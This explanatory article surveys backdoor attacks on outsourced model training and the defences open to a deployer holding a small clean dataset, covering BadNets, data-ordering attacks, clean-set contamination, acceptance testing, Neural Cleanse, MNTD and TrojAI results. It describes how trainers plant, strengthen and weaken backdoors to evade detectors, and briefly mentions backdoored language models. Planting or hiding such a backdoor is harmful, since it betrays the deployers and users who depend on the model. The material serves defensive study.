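# Defending outsourced model training when the deployer holds only a small clean dataset

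## How outsourced training can return a backdoored model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its buyer expects. Anyone who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, and many organisations do not train their own. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. This takes data, skill and expensive hardware, so firms pay a cloud service or a contractor to do it, or they download an already trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Of the practitioners surveyed in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% said they fine-tune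 third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models.

The deployer is the organisation that uses the model and bears the risk (EU law uses the word more narrowly). The trainer is the outside party that trains, fine-tunes or supplies the model, and it may be malicious. To defend against a malicious trainer, the deployer usually has at least a clean set, a small dataset that it believes is free of tampering and has kept from the trainer. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) review 183 papers on backdoor defences and describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption of the literature.

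### The stop sign and the sticker

For example, a car might use a network to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs in camera images. A malicious trainer copies some of the training photographs of stop signs, pastes a small yellow square onto each sign, and changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, and each altered photograph is a poisoned example. A network trained on the original and altered photographs learns to recognise signs in general, but also to classify a stop sign as "speed limit" when it has a yellow square on it.

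Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the attacker wants both to be high. For attackers who want errors but no particular wrong answer, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) computes the success rate as 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs).

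Triggers can take many forms, including a particular pair of sunglasses. Liu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier attack that makes a face recognition network identify anyone wearing them as one chosen person. The attack worked every time, and the network's accuracy on clean inputs was 97.8%. Poisoned examples also don't need false labels. In what Abad and colleagues call clean-label attacks, the attacker alters the image but keeps its correct label, so a person checking labels would see nothing wrong.

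The traffic-sign attack comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who also set out the terms in which later work still describes outsourced training. The deployer chooses the network's architecture (the number of layers, their size and so on) and sends the description and the training data to the trainer, who returns weights. The deployer does not fully trust the trainer. It therefore tests the returned model on a validation set V that it has held back, and accepts the model only if

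accuracy(model, V) ≥ a,

where a is a target fixed beforehand. The target may come from the deployer's experience, from a simpler model that it trained in-house, or from the service contract.

The trainer wants the returned model to pass this test but to give a different answer from an honestly trained model on every input that carries the trigger. The trainer may alter the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. It never sees V, and it cannot change the architecture, because the deployer would notice. The fixed architecture matters little, because Gu and colleagues found that an ordinary network can learn to detect the trigger without any added parts. Their first demonstration used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks misread triggered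 digits in the intended way more than 99.9% of the time.

Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on traffic signs, using a standard object detector and a set of US road photographs with three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. A network trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. They then trained backdoored networks with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, and the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. The corresponding figures were 87.1% and 94.2% for a picture of a bomb, and 90.2% and 93.7% for a picture of a flower. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

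BadNets concludes that all three backdoored networks would pass validation, but that depends on the deployer's accuracy target and on what the deployer measures. The bomb network lost only 2.9 points on average but 12 points on clean speed-limit signs (76.3%, against 88.3% for the honest network), and a deployer with a separate target for each class might well have rejected it. The flower network is more worrying because it beat the honest network on average and lost 3.6 points in its worst class.

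A backdoor can still have a weak effect after a deployer retrains a downloaded model on its own clean data. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US network to recognise five classes of Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish photographs. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network derived from a clean US model. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network derived from the clean model.

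An attacker who can edit weights can strengthen the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had noticed groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before the retraining. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network, which is the loss reported in the paper's abstract. Clean accuracy also dropped to 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest network, which might alert a careful deployer. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives a success rate of about 34%, compared with 98.5% for an untargeted attack on the US network itself, so the surviving backdoor is much weaker. The retraining never changed the layer containing the trigger-detecting neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about a deployer that retrains every layer.

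### Three ways of obtaining a model

A deployer's options for dealing with backdoors depend on what it holds, which differs a good deal between three kinds of purchase.

In case (a) the deployer owns the training data but lacks the computing power to train the model. This is the main scenario of *BadNets*, and recent work still uses it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a victim who has a clean dataset and a chosen architecture and outsources the training to a third party, which plants the backdoor. Such a deployer has more clean data than the phrase "small clean dataset" suggests, because it holds the whole training set. It could, for instance, train a smaller model on that set for comparison.

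In case (b) the deployer buys or downloads a finished model and owns only the clean set. It did not choose the training data and knows only what the supplier discloses about them. Test data published alongside a downloaded model do not count as a clean set, because the supplier has had access to them. The attacker need not be the supplier. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, Gu and colleagues found 22 linked entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file has arrived unaltered. For one popular model the published checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Case (b) also covers language models. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a backdoored base model as one of three ways into the supply chain of AI agents.

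In case (c) the deployer hands a known base model to a fine-tuning service. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, analyse the closed version of such a service, in which the deployer supplies the examples and settings, the provider runs the training, and the weights never leave the provider. The deployer has only black-box access, which lets it send inputs and see outputs, and lacks the white-box access it would need to read the weights. The provider could plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. It could also fine-tune honestly and then answer the deployer's queries with a different model, a risk that does not arise when the deployer runs the model on its own machines. If the base model is open, the service can return the tuned weights, and the deployer can at least compare them with the original weights.

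OpenAI is phasing out the best-known closed fine-tuning service, which customers have used to fine-tune hundreds of thousands of models, according to Jin and colleagues. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company told developers of changes to self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. According to the notice, as quoted in the developer forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can run new training jobs through January 6, 2027, and nobody can after that. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so some customers will keep relying on weights they have never seen.

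The table shows what each party holds. The training transcript records a training run's data order, settings, random seeds and intermediate weights.

| Case | Training data | Weights | Training transcript | Clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Deployer's data, trainer's computers | Deployer, which sends the trainer a copy that the trainer can alter | Trainer during training; deployer after delivery | Trainer | Deployer, from data it held back |
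| (b) Finished model | Supplier | Deployer after a download; supplier alone if it sells only access | Supplier, if it kept one | Deployer, from its own sources |
| (c) Fine-tuning service | Deployer for the fine-tuning examples; the base model's developer for the original training data | Provider for the tuned weights, unless it hands them over; the base model is known | Provider | Deployer, from examples it held back |

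The clean set is the only item the deployer holds in all three rows. The trainer holds the transcript, which would show what the trainer did, in all three.

### Poisoning the data and controlling the training

Much of the literature on backdoors concerns a weaker attacker, who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned images, has a typical set-up. A malicious contributor supplies some of the images, while the defender holds the complete training set, chooses the architecture, runs the training, and has a small clean set for reference. In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) call this data outsourcing and distinguish it from model outsourcing, where the attacker trains the model and the victim never sees the tampered data.

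Filtering makes sense against the first attacker, because the poisoned examples are in a dataset that the defender holds, and a good enough filter will find them. A deployer in case (a) who runs the same filter will find no poisoned examples, because its own data are clean and the poisoned examples exist only on the trainer's machines. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) observes that an attacker outside the data-collection setting is very unlikely to let the defender see any poisoned data before using the trigger. The deployer can't rely on the trainer to run the filter, since the trainer is the suspect. The deployer could demand a copy of the data that the trainer used, but a dishonest trainer would send back the clean original, and the deployer would have no evidence linking the weights it received to that dataset. In case (b), the deployer may have no dataset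 to filter.

Even with a true copy of the training data, the deployer could not rule out a backdoor. The trainer can set weights by hand, as Gu and colleagues did to strengthen the Swedish traffic-sign attack. It can also plant a backdoor using only clean, correctly labeled examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues did this in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) by choosing which examples the network saw and when.

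Their method exploits stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. This procedure feeds the network small batches of examples and, after each batch, shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. The direction comes from the batch's gradient, which adds up the contributions of all its examples, so quite different batches can produce nearly the same shift. The attacker first computes the gradient g that a batch of poisoned images would produce. The attacker then draws batches of untouched images from the real training set and trains the network on the batch X whose gradient is closest to g, meaning the one with the smallest ‖∇L(X) − g‖, where L is the training error. The weights move roughly as they would have under poisoning, though the network never trains on a poisoned image.

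On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an attacker who could read the weights (as any trainer can) reached 91% attack success with a large flag-like trigger. Ordinary poisoning reached over 99%. Clean accuracy was 78.5%, about one percentage point lower than with normal training. The attack is less reliable than poisoning. Its success rate varied by about 13 percentage points in either direction depending on the target class, and a trigger of nine white lines worked only 22% to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A trainer who is free to alter the data would probably poison it instead. But the result shows that a model trained on a clean dataset can still have a backdoor, however good the data filter.

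A fair part of the published defences are no use to a deployer who suspects the trainer. Abad and colleagues class 33% of the defences they reviewed as in-training methods, which require the defender to run the training, and a few per cent more as methods that clean the data beforehand or combine stages. Nearly 60% work on the finished model, so the deployer can still use them. They include Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the model on clean data. Li and colleagues note that a defence designed for a bought-in model also works for someone who trained on a dubious dataset, and that a malicious trainer can also use attacks designed for such datasets.

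The experiments behind these defences often give the trainer less freedom than it would have in practice. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes an outsourced trainer but has it add relabelled, triggered images and otherwise train in the standard way. Most of the attacks in *BadNets* work like that too. Liu and colleagues argue that a paper proposing a defence should instead assume a strong attacker, while a weak one suits a paper presenting an attack because it shows how little the attacker needs.

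## Where a trusted clean dataset comes from and what testing on it shows

Most defences are also tested under easier conditions than a deployer faces. The researchers poison the data themselves, so they know which examples are clean and can set some aside for the defence. A deployer has to find its own clean examples without a record of which ones were poisoned.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that defences usually require clean, correctly labelled data equal to 1% to 5% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is 500 to 2,500 images. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, calls 5% the standard amount.

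A count of clean examples per class is more useful than a percentage to a deployer that bought a finished model and doesn't know how large the training set was. The count varies widely between methods. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses 50 examples per class for text classifiers and reports that 20 still work. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, succeed with 10 images per class, and note that a rival method works with 200 per class but fails with 10. Even a small count per class can require a large dataset when there are many classes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, use 20 images for each of 1,000 classes, or 20,000 in all, to repair CLIP-type models, which match images with text.

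### Where the examples come from

The best source of clean data is probably the deployer's own cameras, staff or records, because the trainer is not involved in collecting it. But in-house collection often depends on outsiders. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where getting clean data would mean monitoring how contributors film and upload it. It adds that organisations hiring machine-learning companies may be reluctant to collect or hand over clean data.

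In-house data may also differ from the data the model was trained on. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that the clean set comes from the same distribution as the training set, which many papers assume without saying so. If a deployer tests an American traffic-sign model on German photographs, the score will be low for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Testing on a set that is too narrow can instead miss a backdoor. For example, photographs taken only in daylight will never include a trigger that appears at night, such as headlight glare.

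A repair can still work when the clean set lacks a class. In the GARD experiments, Wang, Cai and colleagues removed all 20 clean images of the attacker's target class. The repaired model's attack success rate was 0.03%, compared with 0.82% with the full set, and clean accuracy fell by one point. They tested this on one attack and one model.

A deployer that owns the training data can set aside a clean set before sending the rest to the trainer. These examples come from the right distribution, and the trainer has never seen them. They are guaranteed to be clean only if the whole pool is clean, and a pool scraped from the web or bought from a vendor may already contain poisoned examples. If a fraction q of the pool is poisoned, n examples drawn at random are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. For 500 examples, this probability is about 0.7% if 1% of the pool is poisoned and about 61% if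 0.1% is poisoned. For 2,500 examples from the pool poisoned at 0.1%, it falls to about 8%.

Checking the examples by hand improves these odds, but by how much depends on the attack. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 images poisoned by a different attack, and hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies to find them. Each person saw one set of images with their labels. When the attacker had altered both the image and the label, the checkers missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. When the attacker had altered only the image and left a correct label, they missed more than 86%, about as many as if they had flagged a tenth of the images at random. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones.

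At those rates, inspecting the pool poisoned at 1% raises the chance that 500 examples contain no poisoned one from 0.7% to about 58% if the poisoned examples have false labels, but only to about 1.3% if their labels are correct.

Relabelling every image from scratch is better than checking the existing labels. If a stop sign with a yellow square was labelled "speed limit", relabelling changes the label to "stop". Guo and colleagues call a triggered example with its true label a cover sample. Cover samples push a network to ignore the trigger, so this one would help a repair. Relabelling does nothing about a clean-label attack, because the labels were already correct.

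Researchers freely use public test sets as clean data because they are convenient. Pang and colleagues, for example, took their 5,000 clean images from the published test sets of their benchmarks. A real trainer can download the same files and train on them, so that a high score no longer shows how the model handles new inputs. It can also use them to try out the deployer's repair before delivering the model. How much this would help the trainer is unclear, because researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know the defence, as Abad and colleagues found.

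A deployer that takes its clean set from a public test set may get backdoor examples that the publisher added deliberately. *DyePack* (2025) is a tool for catching language models that have trained on a published test set. The publisher mixes in questions that carry a trigger phrase and a randomly chosen answer, and a model that gives too many of those answers has probably seen the set. In one of its experiments, these questions make up 10% of the data.

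### How little contamination it takes

Zeng and colleagues measured how five defences perform when a few poisoned or mislabelled examples get into the clean set. The first, a frequency detector, looks for poisoned images by the traces that triggers leave in the frequency spectrum. MNTD tests whether a network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a backdoored network, and MW-Net trains a network on data with many wrong labels.

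| Defence | Bad examples in the clean set | What the figures measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (AUC; guessing gives 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% |
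| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

The attack success rate without repair was 97.4%, so eight poisoned images undid most of I-BAU's repair. According to the paper's abstract, performance collapses with less than 1% contamination, but in these figures only I-BAU's does. Neural Cleanse's collapsed at 3%, and MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy with a fifth of its set mislabelled. Zeng and colleagues explain the difference between I-BAU and Neural Cleanse by how they use the clean set. Both paste a reconstructed trigger onto some of the clean images and train the network to classify them correctly. I-BAU does this to fewer images, so a handful of poisoned ones can outweigh their effect.

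GARD was far more fragile. Wang, Cai and colleagues added triggered images with the attacker's label to their 20,000 clean images. One added image raised the attack success rate after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, two raised it to 68.68%, and twenty raised it to 98.80%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so the deployer would have noticed nothing. The proportions of added images are less extreme than they look, because all of them went into the target class, which held only 20 clean images, but poisoned examples would also land there in practice. The attack originally poisoned 0.3% of its training data, and a deployer that drew 20,000 examples at random from a pool poisoned at that rate would expect about 60 poisoned ones.

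### Sifting a clean set from suspect data

If the whole pool is suspect, the deployer can try to select a clean subset. This is easier than finding every poisoned example, since a defence needs only a small set, but the subset must contain almost no poisoned examples. Ordinary outlier detection isn't accurate enough. Zeng and colleagues tried five such methods on CIFAR-10, and many of the results were worse than random selection. Against one clean-label attack, a method that measures each image's distance from a reconstructed class centre chose 100 images for the target class, and all 100 were poisoned.

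Their own method, Meta-Sift, starts from the observation that a network trained only on clean examples does badly on poisoned ones. It therefore looks for the split of the data that makes this effect as large as possible. If B is the part to keep, Meta-Sift chooses B to maximise

Σ L(θ*(B), z) over all examples z outside B,

where θ*(B) are the weights that minimise the total training error L on the examples inside B. B must hold equal numbers from each class and at least half of the data, on the assumption that most examples are clean.

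Solving this exactly would mean training a network for every possible split. Meta-Sift instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, which a second, very small network computes from the example's current error. The procedure first trains the main network on all the data for one pass. In a second pass, it alternates between training the main network on the weighted examples and updating the small network so that the weights raise the error on the examples given low weight. It repeats this several times from different random starts, then scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, averages the scores, and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class.

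On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under all twelve attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried. It did the same on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate to 16.42% with a sifted set, slightly lower than with a random clean set. The sifted set is reliably clean as long as it makes up no more than about 5% of the data. Zeng and colleagues also tested two ways for the attacker to adjust the poisoned images to earn high scores. The top 1,000 images were still clean, but the researchers leave open whether a better attack exists.

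Later results are less encouraging. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who downloads a pre-trained image encoder, trains only a few layers on top of it, and can trust neither the encoder nor the data. In this setting, poisoned and clean images look much alike inside the network. Two leading detectors were each given 1,000 clean examples. One found none of the poisoned images, and the other found 32% in one attack and 23% in another.

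Zhang and colleagues respond by selecting examples more strictly. They cluster the images of each class at every layer of the network and keep only those that are in the largest cluster every time. Among these, they prefer images whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. They use the few selected images as seeds for a larger clean set. The network unlearns the seeds while it continues to learn everything else, and the examples it then does worst on are probably clean too. Like Meta-Sift, the method relies on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones in each class.

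A method that is good at choosing clean examples may be poor at finding poisoned ones. *SAGE* (2026) uses Meta-Sift to look for 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Meta-Sift removed 1,000 images, including at most about 105 of the poisoned ones. SAGE removed 769 to 995 images, including more than 480 of the poisoned ones, but its user must already have a set of verified clean examples. The attacks in this comparison used no trigger.

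Clean images sifted from a poisoned dataset seem able to replace a separately collected clean set for repairing a model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports 23 successful defences with a 5% clean set and 25 when the clean images came from a tenth of the poisoned dataset. The number rose to 35 when they came from the whole poisoned dataset, perhaps because that yields more images.

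A sifted set is a worse choice for acceptance testing. Meta-Sift keeps images that the network classifies easily, even after cropping and blurring, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately pick the most typical members of each class. A model will score higher on such images than on the mix it receives in use. Sifting also requires the suspect data, which a deployer that bought a finished model doesn't have.

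### Unlabelled data, unrelated data and no data

Labels are often the expensive part of a clean dataset, and Pang and colleagues show that a backdoored network can be repaired without them. They use the suspect network as a teacher and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs on clean images. The student starts as a copy of the teacher with some weights replaced by random numbers, more in the deep layers than in the shallow ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on the teacher's outputs doesn't restore that link.

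On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 unlabelled images, this cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 99.93% to 3.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.76% to 92.15%. It cut the success rate of a clean-label attack from 99.55% to 1.81%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on labelled images left it at 97.14%. But 5,000 images is 10% of the training set, twice the standard budget, and the images must still be free of the trigger. If a triggered image slipped in, the teacher would give it the attacker's chosen label and the student would learn that label.

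Pang and colleagues also tried images from outside the classes the network was trained on, taken from a reduced version of ImageNet. They describe the results as satisfactory against a majority of attacks, a weaker claim than the one they make for images from the training classes. A deployer with no other clean data could still use such images because they are easy to collect.

Some methods use no clean data, but most of these don't help against a malicious trainer. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report an average attack success rate close to zero without any verified examples, but their defender holds the poisoned dataset and trains the network itself, which an outsourcing deployer can't do. Channel Lipschitz pruning needs only the weights of a delivered network. For each channel, a group of weights that computes one feature, it calculates an upper limit on how much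 the output can change for a given change in the input, then removes the channels whose limit is unusually high for their layer. Zhang and colleagues tested it in their setting at a hundred thresholds and found none that gave both a low attack success rate and high accuracy.

*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) leaves the suspect classifier alone and uses a separate vision-language model to monitor it during deployment, adapting as new inputs arrive. The deployer needs no clean dataset but must trust a second model, which probably also came from someone else.

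### What an acceptance test can show

A deployer with a clean dataset can use it as Gu and colleagues describe, accepting the model if its accuracy is high enough. In the simplest case, the model gets all n examples right, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n if its true error rate is p. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. So after zero errors in 500 examples, the deployer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. With 2,500 examples, the bound is 0.12%.

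The honest traffic-sign network in *BadNets* had an accuracy of 90.0%. On 500 random images, a network with that accuracy would score between about 87.4% and 92.6% in 95% of tests. The network with the yellow-square backdoor scored 89.3%, which is within that range. Reliably detecting that 0.7-point difference would take around 15,000 images. Setting a separate accuracy target for each class works better when the errors are concentrated in particular classes. With 500 signs spread evenly over the three classes, the honest network's score on speed-limit signs would usually stay within 5 points of 88.3%, so the test would almost certainly detect the 12-point loss in the network with the bomb backdoor.

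More data would narrow these ranges but would not solve the main problem, which is that the bound covers only inputs like those in the sample. The deployer has no triggered inputs to sample, so a model that makes no errors on 500 clean images may still have an attack success rate of 100%.

A random sample of clean data can reveal a backdoor by chance only if the trigger sometimes occurs naturally. If 1 in 10,000 real inputs carries the trigger, a sample of 500 has about a 5% probability of including at least one. The deployer would need about 30,000 inputs to raise that to 95%. It would also have to notice the failure, and on a network with 90% accuracy, one triggered failure among 500 images would appear alongside about 50 ordinary mistakes. If the set contains no triggers, testing on it cannot reveal a triggered failure, however large the set is. A cautious deployer may even make detection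 less likely by discarding every photograph of a sign with a sticker on it, since those are the inputs most likely to expose the backdoor.

If the deployer knew the trigger, it could paste the yellow square onto all 500 images and measure the attack success rate to within a few percentage points. Otherwise it has to search for the trigger.

### Why the repair set cannot be the test set

The 3/n bound holds for a model that was final before anyone drew the test examples. A repair changes the weights to fit the clean set. A large network can memorise 500 images, and if it does, zero errors on those images are not evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

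The problem remains even if the deployer uses the test examples only to choose between repaired versions. Suppose it tries 20 settings, all of which give a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92.5% on 500 images by luck. Versions of one network tend to fail on the same images, so the actual overestimate would be smaller, though not zero.

Xu and colleagues audited a published benchmark that had set the threshold for a pruning method called ANP by looking at attack success on the test set, which a real deployer could never do. Running a repair on a network with no backdoor shows how much accuracy the repair removes. ANP removed 2.49 points with the benchmark's threshold and 6.44 points when Xu and colleagues chose the threshold without the attack success information.

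Contamination is another reason to use separate data for repair and testing. If a poisoned image is in a shared set, the repair trains the network to give the attacker's label, and the test then counts that label as correct. Splitting the set doesn't fully fix this, because both halves come from the same pool, so a test set from a different source is safer.

Using separate examples for repair and testing makes the test less precise. A deployer with 500 examples that uses half for repair has 250 left for testing, which doubles the upper bound on the error rate after zero observed errors to 1.2%. Pang and colleagues had enough data to keep the sets separate because they could divide whole benchmark test sets. The deployer should also keep the test half from the trainer after rejecting a model. If it sends back the misclassified images as evidence, the trainer can fit the next version to them.

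## Searching a delivered model for a backdoor

A deployer that doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the model, a method called trigger inversion. Using the model's weights, the deployer calculates how a small change to each pixel would shift the model's output. It then uses the results to search, step by step, for a single alteration that makes the model assign nearly all the images in the clean set to the same wrong class. A customer of a closed fine-tuning service can't run this search because it doesn't have the weights.

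### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, which is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. To make a clean network read every traffic sign as "speed limit", an attacker would have to cover much of each image. If the network has a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, adding that square is enough. The smallest alteration that leads to the attacker's class can therefore be no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the smallest alterations that lead to other classes.

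The method takes each class t in turn and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image x. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The search then chooses m and Δ to minimise, over the clean images,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|,

where f is the network, ℓ measures how far its output is from the answer t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The first term rewards alterations that produce the wrong answer t, and the second penalises large ones. The weight λ changes during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class t.

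This gives one mask size per class, and the remaining step is to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose a ten-class network yields masks of 14, 50, 54, 57, 60, 60, 63, 66, 71 and 75 pixels. The median is 60. The distances from it are 46, 10, 6, 3, 0, 0, 3, 6, 11 and 15, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 6. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

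index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Here the divisor is 8.9, so the first class has an index of 46 ÷ 8.9 = 5.2 and the second has an index of 1.1. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index exceeds 2, which in this example means any mask below about 42 pixels.

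Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The triggers covered about 1% of the image in four networks and 7% in the other two. All six networks scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. On the traffic-sign network, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place and covered 14.7 pixels, compared with 16 for the real one. On one of the face networks, the reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the image from the real one and covered 311 pixels instead of 3,481. A reconstructed trigger can therefore work without resembling the attacker's.

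In these experiments the search used the whole training set, though Wang and colleagues report similar results with test images. Searching a face network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped early on unpromising classes. A full search of their largest networks could take 17 days.

The threshold of 2 is less strict than it looks because the method tests every class, and each test can raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues treat a class above the threshold as having a better than 95% probability of being an outlier. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. A clean network would then raise at least one false alarm about 21% of the time with ten classes and about 63% of the time with 43. On the backdoored face network with 1,283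 classes, the method flagged the right class and wrongly flagged 23 others, compared with about 29 false alarms expected under a bell curve. But it flagged none on the clean version of the same network, so the bell curve is only a rough guide.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any image, and that most classes have no backdoor. A trainer can break each of these assumptions. A trigger that slightly warps the whole picture can't be reproduced by a small patch. A trigger that works only on stop signs won't change how the model classifies the other clean images. And if five of the ten classes above had masks of 14 pixels, the median would fall to 37 and the MAD would rise to 23, so none of the five would score above 0.7.

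The trainer can also hide an ordinary small-patch backdoor by weakening it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was designed to find, and gradually reduced the training signal from the poisoned examples. The anomaly index fell as the signal weakened, and with a very weak signal, half of the ten networks passed Neural Cleanse's test. In the ten-class example, this drop would be like the first mask growing from 14 to 44 pixels, which lowers its index from 5.2 to 1.8.

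Five passes out of ten is a rough estimate, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Weakening a backdoor to conceal it may also make it work less often. Jia and colleagues count any attack success rate above chance as a successful attack. That is a low bar, but a sticker that hides a stop sign from one car in three would still be a serious fault. Jia and colleagues conclude that existing defences are insufficient for outsourced training, although Neural Cleanse is the only one they tested in this way. They propose instead having several providers repeat parts of the training and comparing the results.

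### Detectors that learn from example models

Other detectors are trained on examples of backdoored and clean models. In MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection; "trojan" is another word for backdoor), the defender uses its clean set to train many small networks for the same task as the delivered model and plants backdoors with varied triggers in some of them. The defender feeds all of these networks the same inputs and trains a meta-classifier to tell the backdoored ones from the clean ones by their outputs. To test the delivered model, the defender feeds it those inputs and runs the meta-classifier on its outputs. Black-box access is enough if the service returns confidence scores.

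This method doesn't assume a particular form of trigger, but it does assume that the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones the defender planted. It also requires training a large collection of networks, which makes it poorly suited to an organisation that outsourced training because it lacked computing power. The clean dataset must also be almost free of contamination, as Zeng and colleagues showed in their contamination tests.

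IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested both kinds of detector at much greater scale in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. For each round, the organisers trained a collection of models with and without backdoors. They released some with labels so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest for testing on a closed server at NIST, the US standards institute. They released many labelled models in early rounds, but only one clean model and one backdoored model in some later rounds.

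The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the best results from trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues describe as arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
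| Text classification, question answering and similar | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents in simple simulated worlds | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Android malware | 1 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures overstate how well the method works. The table covers only 17 of the 26 rounds counted by the programme's analysts, mostly those in which trigger inversion worked acceptably. It also shows only the best team's results. In the image round of February 2021, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

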